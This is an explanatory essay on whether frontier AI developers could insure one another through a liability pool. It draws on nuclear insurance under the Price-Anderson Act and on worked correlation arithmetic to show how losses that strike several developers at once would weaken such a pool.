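# Can frontier AI developers insure one another if they might fail together?

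## What is a liability pool, and why does it matter whether its members fail together?

In a liability pool, several parties each pay part of the loss when any one of them owes compensation for harm. Shipowners and nuclear plant operators have long used pools, usually because one accident could cost more than a single insurer would cover. Researchers and policy analysts now propose something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, in case one of their systems causes a catastrophe. A pool protects its members best when their losses come at different times, because losses that come together leave every member owing money when it has the least to spare.

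Liability insurance pays what a policyholder legally owes to other people, unlike the insurance that covers damage to the policyholder's own house. If a careless owner starts a fire that spreads next door, and a court holds the owner responsible, the liability insurer pays the neighbour, up to the policy's limit. In return, the owner pays a premium every year. Liability matters most in an AI catastrophe because most of the victims would be strangers to the company. But the insurer pays only if someone suffers harm and a court holds the developer responsible for it.

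### A hundred houses

House fires are a simpler example than lawsuits. Suppose a town has 100 households, each with a house worth $300,000 and a 1% chance of losing it to fire in any given year. The average loss is $3,000 per household per year, but each household loses either nothing or the full $300,000, so a household that wanted to be safe on its own would have to set aside $300,000.

Suppose the households agree to pay for one another's fires, and a fire in one house does not make a fire in another more or less likely. In most years, there will be one fire or none. Five or more houses will burn in only about one year in 290. A common fund of $1.2 million, enough for four houses, therefore covers the losses in nearly every year and costs each household $12,000. Combining losses that do not all happen together lowers the risk per member, which insurers call diversification.

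Now suppose the same houses stand in a wooden city where fire spreads from roof to roof, so that all of them burn in one year out of a hundred and none burn in the other years. Each house still has a 1% chance of burning and the average loss is still $3,000, but when the fire comes, the $1.2 million fund can pay only 4% of the losses. To pay in full, it would need $30 million, or $300,000 from each household, which is what each would have needed without the pool. Statisticians use a correlation, written ρ, to measure how strongly losses at two members tend to occur together. It is 0 in the town of separate fires and 1 in the wooden city.

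Real places fall somewhere between these extremes. If a fire burns only the houses on one side of the river, the households on the other side can still pay half the bill, which leaves the victims better off. Dividing a loss among members in this way is called risk sharing, and it can be worth having even where pooling has made the total loss no easier to predict.

The households could buy cover from a commercial company, whose shareholders provide the capital and take the profit. They could instead form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, keeping the surplus after good years and covering the shortfall after bad ones. Or they could keep their money in the bank and each promise to pay up to $12,000 after a fire. Insurers call this payment a retrospective premium, and American law requires nuclear operators to be ready to pay one. Members don't have to tie up cash in years without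 a fire. But the arrangement works only if they can still pay after one, and in the wooden city the members who owe the money will have just lost their houses.

An insurer or a pool can buy reinsurance, which uses outside money to cover its large losses. A reinsurer with contracts in fifty cities can pay for one burnt city much as the town paid for one burnt house, provided that the cities do not burn together. A pool whose members fail together can therefore survive if an outsider has enough money and enough unrelated business to absorb the common loss. Available capital limits how much even that outsider can cover, which insurers call its capacity, as Trout explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Volatile losses use up capacity faster because insurers must hold a larger buffer against them.

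### Few developers, little cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading frontier developers. Meta, SpaceX's AI division and several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, train models that are not far behind. There are three frontier developers or perhaps ten, depending on how strictly one defines "frontier", and a pool of American companies might have four or five members.

Suppose the town were that small, with five households sharing their fire losses and again no correlation between fires. To be useful, their fund must be able to rebuild at least one house, so each household has to put in $60,000. That is twenty times its average yearly loss, compared with four times in the town of 100. Each household still needs far less money than it would alone, but five members provide little diversification, and any correlation reduces it further.

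Developers might accept such terms because the ordinary insurance market offers them so little. Many corporate policies were written before generative AI and do not mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent-AI exposure. Insurers have begun to eliminate it by adding exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued an exclusion for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has its own.

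Insurers have moved quickly to seek permission to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025, Wilkins reported in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* that three major insurers had asked regulators for it. In 2026, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't mean it has done so, and most of the policies in question belong to companies that use AI. The figures are therefore good evidence that insurers are wary of covering AI, but only indirect evidence about cover for the companies that build the models.

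Fewer figures are available for developers themselves, but they suggest the same thing. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, according to CSIS, though the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites one person familiar with the policy who said the true amount was much lower. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, as Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Specialist AI policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $300 million policy would have paid 3% of the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, which Trout puts at roughly $10 billion.

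The AI insurance market may mature with time. Semafor, a news outlet, compared it to cyber insurance, where insurers in the 2010s lacked historical data, took heavy losses, and then adapted with higher premiums, narrower cover and better models. The comparison is fair for everyday AI losses but less reassuring for catastrophes, because the insurers adapted partly by narrowing cover, and CSIS estimates that the whole process took about 20 years.

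In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The company filed the prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It also disclosed that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

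Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, and they list remote possibilities alongside likely ones, so the passage doesn't show how probable such an incident is. It is better evidence of how large one could be, because a company about to sell shares has little to gain from telling buyers that it might not find enough insurance anywhere.

A mutual would fill part of the gap with the developers' own money. Trout, a research fellow at a start-up that works on AI insurance, proposes one in which AI companies insure each other and pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity. Without it, Trout expects the richest companies to insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, as Google and Microsoft already do, while smaller rivals go uninsured. Trout concedes that pooling is not very effective for catastrophic risks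 and argues for a mutual largely because of the safety work it would do. CSIS instead wants Congress to prepare a government backstop similar to the one in American nuclear law, a public promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers.

### Two kinds of correlation

People in insurance often talk about correlated AI losses, but they usually mean a different danger from the one a pool of developers faces, so it helps to name the two separately.

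Customer correlation is the tendency of one developer's many customers to suffer losses together. Suppose 10,000 businesses build on the same model and an update introduces an error. In the same week, banks give bad advice, clinics misfile results, and shops misprice stock. An insurer that thought these policyholders were unrelated finds that, for this kind of error, they act as a single risk. Leung and colleagues list the independence of losses among their six conditions for insurability, and they identify the concentration of customers on a few models as the only truly new insurance problem that AI brings. CSIS likewise warns that one model failure could cause thousands of losses at once, and compares this to terrorism or a pandemic. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re makes the same argument in a white paper that Bolivar described in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model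 failures*.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, gave the best-known version of this warning in the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. He made two separate points. The first was about size: "we don't yet have enough capacity for [model] providers." The second was that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". This second point concerns a mistake by a single provider, and Leung and colleagues read it the same way. On their reading, insurers might absorb one very large loss at one policyholder, but they cannot readily price an upstream error that spreads across many.

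In *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025), the Aon executive told a US Senate subcommittee that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools", and that job losses, market turmoil and liability claims might all follow from a general upheaval caused by AI. Such an upheaval could well involve several developers. But Kalinich was concerned with insurers' total losses across all their business, and he left open whether one developer's failure makes another's more likely.

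Developer correlation is the tendency of several developers to suffer losses together, and it can make a pool fail. Suppose five developers agree to split any member's loss equally. An error at one of them costs 10,000 customers $1 million each, and every customer recovers the money from the developer. Customer correlation is extremely high because the same error harmed all of them, but the pool still works, since each member pays $2 billion of the $10 billion loss. Now suppose all five developers' models have the same flaw, and it is discovered in all of them in the same month, at the same cost to each developer. The total loss is $50 billion and each member pays $10 billion, the same as it would have paid without a pool.

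How much of the first danger reaches a developer depends on its contracts. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability, which leaves much of the loss with the businesses that use the models. But according to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear another party's losses without limit. Where a developer has made such promises to its customers, many small losses add up to one enormous claim on that developer. This makes a member's worst loss bigger, but it doesn't make the other members more likely to have such a loss too.

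Developers can also face losses together when their customers are unaffected. For example, authors have brought copyright claims against both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies' customers did not suffer widespread losses at the same time.

Kalinich's warning is therefore a reason to expect that one member's worst loss would be very large. Whether a rival would be hit at the same time depends on other facts, such as how far the companies use the same training data, methods, suppliers and safety techniques. No one can find the answer in claims records, because no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe these proposals address.

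It is unclear to what extent frontier developers would suffer their worst losses at the same time. If those losses would mostly come one at a time, even a pool of five members could provide much of the coverage that ordinary insurers decline to offer. If they would mostly come at once, the pool would need either money from outside its membership or a purpose other than diversification.

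## Does nuclear pooling depend on accidents being independent?

Proposals to insure catastrophic AI harm often copy nuclear power because American reactor operators have promised since 1975 to pay part of the damage if any one of their plants harms the public. The promise now covers 95 reactors. It works only if, when one operator has an accident, nearly all of the others have avoided one and are still earning enough to pay. That does not require accidents to be fully independent.

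### Who pays after an American reactor accident

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but insurers offered far less cover than a serious accident might require, and companies hesitated to build reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. In its current form, which runs to the end of 2065, the Act provides money for victims in layers, each of which pays only when the one below it has run out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, published the current figures in its July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

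Ordinary insurance forms the first layer. The owners of each site buy $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), and the average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025. ANI is itself a pool, but its members are insurance and reinsurance companies, not reactor operators. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC to send to Congress, explains that insurers chose pooling to spread the risk from a small number of reactors among many companies. The country had too few reactors for an insurer to diversify by covering more of them, so each took a small share of the risk from every reactor and could rely on its unrelated business in houses, cars and factories to absorb a loss.

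ANI can also spread a loss over time. About 55 sites together pay it roughly $80 million a year, so a full $500 million loss would equal about six years of premiums. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that ANI's monopoly makes this possible. An insurer with competitors could not count on keeping its customers for six years while it charged them for an old accident.

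The operators provide the second layer through the retrospective premiums mentioned earlier. If claims exceed $500 million, they divide the excess equally among all the reactors in the plan, up to a maximum for each one. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) set that maximum at $158,026,000 per accident, with no more than $24,714,000 due in any one year. The plan covers 95 reactors, of which 94 are operating and one is closed, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, whose owners still belong to the plan. Together they would owe up to about $15 billion. Victims would wait for much of it, because the yearly limit holds the total to about $2.3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the last instalment would arrive in the seventh year.

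If $15 billion is not enough, each operator owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total for one accident to roughly $16.3 billion. This is also the legal limit on liability, so victims cannot sue the operator for more. For damage above the limit, *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains these rules, commits Congress to review the accident and take "whatever action is determined to be necessary". This is weaker than a true government backstop because it names no amount and a future Congress would have to vote for the money.

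The government used to carry much more of the risk. In 1957, private insurers could provide only $60 million per accident, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress added the operators' layer in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, and reduced the government's share as the private layers grew. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the operators' layer reached $400 million and ordinary insurance provided $160 million. Together they matched the original total of $560 million, and the government's promise to large reactors ended.

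Ordinary insurance contributed little to the later growth in cover. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that, in 2019 dollars, the $450 million available in 2017 was worth about a tenth less than the $60 million available in 1960. The increase in cover after inflation came from the operators' promises to one another, which had value because the operators of so many reactors made them.

### What Three Mile Island tested

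In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over local economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses.

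The first layer held $140 million at the time, according to the NRC, so the other operators owed nothing. They have never had to pay, because no American accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can get money to evacuees quickly, but it did not test whether dozens of competing companies would pay $158 million per reactor for another company's mistake.

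The accident cost the plant's owners far more than it cost the insurers. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on claims from the public. Price-Anderson does not cover an operator's own property, and the NRC worried that the next operator to have an accident might not be able to afford the cleanup. It therefore began requiring operators to carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the reactor.

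Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently sells this insurance. NEIL is a mutual, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a review for people interested in AI governance. It also sells outage cover, which helps operators buy replacement electricity when accidental damage keeps a reactor out of service.

NEIL mainly insures nuclear operators against damage to their own plants and the loss of their own output. People who want AI developers to form a mutual look to it as a model, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses it as an example of an industry insuring itself. Harm to the public is covered separately. ANI, which insurers own, provides the first layer, and federal law requires the operators' layer above it. A close copy of NEIL for AI would cover a developer's wrecked data centre or lost sales, but not the harm to the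 public that AI proposals are mostly about. That harm has no natural ceiling comparable to the cost of cleaning up one site.

### Shutdowns spread further than accidents

Reactor accidents are less independent than house fires. All American power reactors belong to one of two basic types, a few manufacturers supplied them, and one agency regulates them. A flaw in a shared part or a mistake in a shared rule could affect dozens of plants. Something like this has happened in both France and Japan, for very different reasons.

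EDF, the company that runs all of France's reactors, found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant in late 2021. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks in hot water. EDF then found similar cracks at Chooz, a plant of the same design, and at Penly, which has a different design. At one point in 2022, 12 of the country's 56 reactors were shut down for checks or repairs related to the problem, and others were shut down for routine maintenance. EDF made a record loss that year, partly because it had to buy expensive electricity to replace what it could not generate and partly because the government capped power prices.

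The cracks released no radiation. A weakened pipe causes an accident only if it breaks and the other safety systems fail to cope. There would be two accidents to pay for only if this happened at two plants at about the same time. Corrosion is slow and advances at a different pace in each pipe, so EDF had time to find the weakness at one plant and check the others.

Japan's shutdown followed the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami knocked out the power supply on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. The same earthquake and tsunami struck three other nuclear plants on that coast, but none of them melted down. The reactors that failed together were mostly at one site, behind one sea wall. American insurance rules fit this pattern fairly well, since the first layer provides $500 million per site, regardless of the number of reactors there.

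Japan had 54 reactors before the disaster. Those still running afterwards shut for regular inspections and stayed closed, because the authorities wanted new safety checks and many local communities opposed a restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two started again that summer, but the whole fleet was idle from September 2013 until August 2015.

A fleet-wide shutdown makes a second accident less likely, because a stopped reactor is much safer than a running one. But it also takes away the revenue from which the other operators in the pool would pay for the first accident. Nine years before Fukushima, the lawyer Guttman (2002) warned a US Senate subcommittee, in *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, that one accident might lead to shutdowns across the board and leave the owner of a large fleet without the income to pay its retrospective premiums.

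Japan did make the other nuclear operators contribute after the Fukushima accident. The government backed a new public body with its credit and required every nuclear operator to pay into it each year. That body advanced compensation money to Fukushima's owner. This suggests that members can be made to pay after an accident, but the money reached victims on time because the state supplied it first.

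American law has a similar provision. If operators cannot pay their premiums on time, the NRC must guarantee the payments or may reinsure them, and it can ask Congress for money or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. It can then recover a missed payment through a claim on the plant and its revenue, and the operator may have to agree in advance to lose its licence if it defaults. A temporary shutdown would not cancel any operator's debt, but permanent closures reduce the number of members, and the NRC once supported a higher yearly premium for this reason.

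### Two or three accidents in one year

The law charges the retrospective premium separately for each accident. On paper, two accidents at different sites in the same year would therefore each be covered by the full $500 million of insurance and the full $15 billion from the operators. Each operator would owe twice as much as for a single accident.

The NRC may reduce the yearly payments when more than one accident happens in a calendar year, but operators must pay the difference later, with interest. The last column below assumes that the NRC limits each reactor to one normal payment of $24.7 million a year and divides the money equally between the accidents.

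| Accidents in one year | Most each reactor could owe in total | Most each reactor could owe per year | Money per year for each accident if payments stay at the normal level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $158 million | $24.7 million | $2.35 billion |
| Two | $316 million | $49.4 million | $1.17 billion |
| Three | $474 million | $74.1 million | $0.78 billion |

With payments held at that level, operators would still be paying in the thirteenth year for two accidents and in the twentieth year for three. Victims would need the government to advance most of the money.

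Without the reduction, some operators might not be able to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues studied the finances of selected operators and concluded that the most they could afford was between $20 million and $50 million a year. Annual payments for one accident would be near the bottom of that range, payments for two would be at the very top, and payments for three would be well above it. Above $50 million, they expect trouble for smaller companies and for those with several reactors.

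Companies with several reactors own much of the fleet. Guttman described a merger that had put 16 plants under one owner. At today's rates, an owner of 16 reactors would owe about $395 million a year after one accident and almost $1.2 billion a year after three. Its bankruptcy would remove about a sixth of the second layer. In *Senate Hearing 107-666*, a U.S. Senate hearing, one speaker asked how to make sure that companies can pay premiums they owe only after an accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, looked at plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to pay a subsidiary's debts.

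The premium after one accident is manageable for a reactor that keeps running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the $24.7 million premium is about 8% of its revenue. After three accidents, the share rises to 24%. If the regulator has closed the reactor, its owner must cover even a single accident's premium from savings, other power plants or customers, while most staff and maintenance costs continue.

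So how likely is a second accident in the same year? Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, apparently for the whole American fleet. If accidents were independent, the chance of two or more in any given year would be about 1 in 76,000. Now suppose that one accident in a hundred came with another at a different site because of a shared flaw. The chance of a double accident would be nearly five times as high, at about 1 in 15,500. (Engineers use a number called the beta factor for the share of failures that come from common causes.)

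That is a large departure from independence, but it would hardly affect the pool's ability to cover claims, because 99 accidents in 100 would still happen alone, with every other operator available to pay. The pool would struggle only if a substantial share of accidents came in groups, or if a single accident reliably stopped the other operators from earning.

A single accident could also cost more than the pool can pay. In studies that Arceneaux and colleagues collected from American plants, the worst projected accident caused $6 billion to $57 billion in economic damage beyond the site, depending on the plant. They put Fukushima's damages above $200 billion, more than 12 times what all the American layers together could pay. The pool could fall short even if accidents were perfectly independent, because the limit on each member's payment fixes the size of the fund.

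### What a handful of developers could copy

Retrospective premiums would let AI developers keep their cash until a catastrophe happened. But if five developers each promised the nuclear maximum of $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. Each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear operators' $15 billion.

A small pool also loses a larger share of its payers with each failure. Suppose every failure costs the pool $15 billion and a member that fails can pay nothing. If 95 separate companies owned the reactors, one failure would cost each of the other 94 about $160 million, and three failures would cost each of the remaining 92 about $490 million, roughly three times as much. With five developers, one failure would cost each of the other four $3.75 billion, and three failures would cost each of the remaining two $22.5 billion, six times as much. The nuclear pool can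 tolerate an occasional double or triple accident because the number of payers barely changes, but a pool of five cannot.

Legislators could extend many of the legal arrangements for nuclear power to frontier AI. Price-Anderson makes pool membership a condition of operating a large reactor, so an operator must stay in the pool even if it thinks another is careless. It also directs claims to the operator even when a supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue. Trout (2024) recommends much the same for frontier developers. They alone would be liable for catastrophes, regardless of fault, and the law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance. Trout (2025) adds that the law should bar developers from using captive insurers to meet this requirement and should encourage a specialised insurer or mutual.

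These rules would determine who pays, but they would not make failures less likely to coincide. Trout (2024) draws the comparison with nuclear power without discussing whether developers might fail together. If two developers' models had the same flaw, exclusive liability would produce two large claims on the same small pool. Nuclear operators have had some protection because their plants are far apart and because processes such as corrosion are slow enough to leave time for inspection. Software developers have less protection of either kind, since an attacker who finds a weakness in several models can use it against all of them on the same day.

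The Japanese shutdown may be the part of the nuclear record that applies most directly to AI. After one AI catastrophe, a government might order every developer to withdraw its most capable models until it understood the cause, and customers might leave even without such an order. The other developers would then owe their largest payments just as their income fell, even though their own systems had not failed. Guttman suggested that Congress could make nuclear owners prepay their premiums or hold a reserve before they took over a licence. Developers could do the same, but they would then have to set aside cash in advance, which retrospective premiums were supposed to avoid.

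## How much does correlation take away from a pool?

A short formula shows how much diversification a pool loses at a given correlation, whether the pool has 95 members, like the nuclear one, or only six. The formula works well for ordinary variation in losses, but it can be badly wrong for the very rare years that a catastrophe pool exists to cover.

### The effective number of members

Variance, written σ², is the average squared distance of a loss from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that spread in dollars. Suppose a pool has N members whose yearly losses each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' losses is ρ.

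The variance of the pool's total loss has two parts. Each of the N members contributes its own σ². Each member also pairs with each of the N − 1 others, and every such pairing adds ρσ², because losses that rise together push the total further from its average. The variance of the total is therefore

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Each member pays one Nth of the total. Dividing an amount by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of the average loss is

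σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As members join, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards ρ. Adding members therefore cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

If the members were independent, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of members, which is the number of independent members that would produce the same spread:

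N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Actual members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 95 | 95 | 49 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 2 |

A pool of 95 members with a correlation of 0.01 spreads risk as well as 49 independent members would. Six members with a correlation of 0.5 spread it only as well as 1.7 would. The standard deviation of each member's share is 14% of what the member would face alone in the larger pool, and 76% in the smaller one. Recruiting would barely help the smaller pool, because going from 6 members to 95 at a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number by only 0.3. Its members would gain far more from becoming less alike.

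When failures are rare, the correlation ρ between two members of a pool is roughly the amount by which one member's failure raises the chance that the other fails too. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) is about borrowers who default, but its arithmetic applies to any event that either happens or doesn't. If each member fails with probability p, two given members both fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that the second fails when the first has failed, which is p + ρ(1 − p). If p is 1%, that chance is 1% for independent members, about 2% when ρ is 0.01, and about 50% when ρ is 0.5.

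When one of six members fails and ρ is 0.5, about 2.5 of the other five fail with it on average. Failures come in groups of about 3.5, and dividing the six members by 3.5 gives the effective number, 1.7.

For reactors, even 0.01 is pessimistic, because it implies that each accident would come with almost one more, on average, among the other 94. If only one accident in a hundred came with a second, as in the earlier nuclear example, the correlation between two given reactors would be about 0.0002 at most, and the effective number would be above 93.

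### The beta factor

Engineers met the same problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, and with a third pump, all three fail 1 time in a million. But the pumps may fail together because they share a design flaw, a power supply or a technician who made the same mistake on each.

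Since the 1970s, nuclear reliability analysts have described this with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all the components at once. If β is 0.1, a common cause disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000. Including independent failures, the pair fails about eleven times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A third identical pump helps very little, because a common cause that disables the first two disables it as well.

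When failures are rare and a shared cause always strikes every member, β and ρ are almost equal. The beta factor has the advantage that people can argue about it in concrete terms, by listing the possible causes of a developer's worst loss and asking which would also strike its rivals.

The basic version is crude because a real shared cause may affect only two members. Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models, with separate probabilities for two, three or more simultaneous failures, estimated from plant records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so the extra detail would mostly be guesswork.

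### Six firms and one shock

Suppose six developers each face a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion catastrophe and agree to split every loss equally. Their combined expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, or $200 million per firm.

If the catastrophes are independent, 94.1% of years have none and 5.7% have exactly one. Two or more firms fail in about 0.15% of years, or roughly once every 685 years.

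Insurers often plan for a 1-in-250-year loss, the amount that a year's losses have a 0.4% chance of reaching or exceeding. Losses here come in steps of $20 billion, so no amount has exactly that chance, and the usual convention is to take the largest amount with at least a 0.4% chance. The pool has a 5.9% chance of losing $20 billion or more and a 0.15% chance of losing $40 billion or more, so its 1-in-250-year loss is $20 billion, or $3.3 billion per firm. A firm on its own has a 1% chance of a catastrophe, which is above 0.4%, so it would have to plan for the full $20 billion, six times as much as in the pool.

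Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from a shared cause, so that β is 0.5. In 0.5% of years, a shock strikes all six firms at once. Separate causes bring each firm's total risk to 1%. The expected loss is still $1.2 billion a year. But the pool now has a 0.5% chance of losing $120 billion, which is above the 0.4% threshold, so the 1-in-250-year loss is $120 billion. Each firm's share is $20 billion, the same amount it would have to plan for alone.

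Although the pool doesn't reduce the capital a firm needs for a 1-in-250-year loss, it halves the firm's chance of owing the full $20 billion, from 1% of years to about 0.5%. In another 2.9% of years, one firm fails alone and each of the six pays $3.3 billion.

The correlated pool faces claims in 3.5% of years, compared with 5.9% for the independent pool, because the same expected loss is concentrated in fewer years, with larger losses in each. The chance of ten years without a claim is 70% if the firms share the shock and 55% if they are independent. A first decade without claims would therefore be weak evidence for the shared shock, though members would probably take it as a sign that the pool was working.

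A small change in the shock's probability can also make the 1-in-250-year loss jump. If the shock has a 0.3% chance instead of 0.5%, and each firm's total risk stays at 1%, the pool's 1-in-250-year loss falls back to $20 billion, the same as if the firms were independent. The $120 billion loss is still possible but is now too rare to affect the figure. Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 0.4% of years, is a better measure for this purpose.

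| | Independent | 0.3% shared shock | 0.5% shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two firms | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Effective number of members | 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Expected loss per year | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Chance of two or more losses in a year | 0.15% | 0.37% | 0.54% |
| 1-in-250-year loss | $20 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 0.4% of years | $27 billion | $99 billion | $120 billion |

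For still rarer catastrophes, a regulator who relied only on the 1-in-250-year loss could prefer a pool whose members all fail together to one whose members fail independently. Suppose each of the six firms has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. If they always fail together, the pool loses $120 billion in one year in 1,000, so its 1-in-250-year loss is zero. If they fail independently, the pool has a 0.6% chance each year of losing at least $20 billion, so its 1-in-250-year loss is $20 billion.

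### More members cannot dilute a shared shock

The table raises the question of whether a bigger pool would do better. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a theorem about this for large groups of AI agents, which act on their own initiative as well as answer questions. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, ask how a bank or market should measure the risk of running many agents at once.

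They split each agent's harm into two parts. One comes from a common shock, which happens with probability p and adds harm M to the average agent. The other is specific to the agent and independent of both the shock and the other agents' specific harms, with mean μ and finite variance. They again measure risk by expected shortfall. Here t is the fraction of worst cases it covers, and p is assumed to be at most t.

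As the number of agents grows, their separate harms average out to μ. The shock doesn't average out, because it strikes everyone in the same episode. All the episodes with a shock fall within the worst fraction t, where they make up a share p/t of the cases. The expected shortfall per agent therefore approaches

Mp/t + μ

The expected harm is only Mp + μ. The gap between the two remains no matter how many agents join, unless p is zero.

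In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the shock has a 3% chance and causes 1 unit of harm, each agent's own harm averages 0.15, and the measure covers the worst 5% of cases. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those cases, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an expected harm of 0.18. When they simulated a group of 2,048 agents, the measure settled at 0.752. They chose the inputs to illustrate the theorem and did not estimate them from data.

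Adding firms to the six-firm pool likewise helps much less if they share a shock. With a 0.3% shared shock, the average loss in the worst 0.4% of years is about $16.4 billion per firm, and it would still be about $15 billion with an unlimited number of firms. Without the shock, the same expansion would reduce the loss from $4.6 billion to $0.2 billion.

However, the theorem concerns agents that all run on one foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products), not rival developers. The shocks Nagaraj and Lee have in mind are a bad update to that model or an attack that works on every copy. This is the customer correlation described earlier. The algebra would also hold for rival developers if a single shock struck them all, but the theorem assumes such a shock and is not evidence that one exists. If the shock cost the average member only a fifth as much, the part of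 the floor that comes from it would be a fifth as high.

A second theorem in the same work is closer to the case of rival developers. Every agent runs on a different model and no shock hits them directly, but the agents respond to one another's behaviour, more strongly when conditions are bad. In the worked example, an agent passes on 10% of its peers' average harm in normal times and 60% under stress. That alone raises expected shortfall to 0.292, compared with an expected harm of 0.173, and adding more agents doesn't remove the gap. So if agents from several developers traded in the same market, different training would not be enough to make their losses independent.

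This result depends on agents relying on one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite experiments in which language models followed the crowd less often than human professionals did, although instructions to maximise profit made the models follow it more often. Nobody has yet tested whether stress has the same effect.

Nagaraj and Lee also acknowledge that p would be hard to estimate. A company's whole history might contain one group-wide failure or none, so p, the number that matters most, has the least data behind it. They suggest trying several plausible values and checking how much the result changes, which is also a sensible way to read the six-firm table.

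### Two pools with the same correlation

Even a perfect estimate of ρ would not be enough to determine how bad a pool's worst year could be, because ρ describes only pairs of members, and that year's losses depend on how many members fail together.

Suppose again that six firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, and that the correlation between any two is 0.1. Two different pools can fit these numbers. In the first, one firm fails in 2.7% of years, two fail in 1.6%, and more than two never fail in the same year. In the second, one firm fails in 5.3% of years, all six fail in 0.11% (about once in 900 years), and no number in between ever fails.

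Both pools have an effective number of four, but the first can never lose more than $40 billion, while the second can lose $120 billion. The 1-in-250-year loss is again misleading, because it is higher for the first pool ($40 billion) than for the second ($20 billion).

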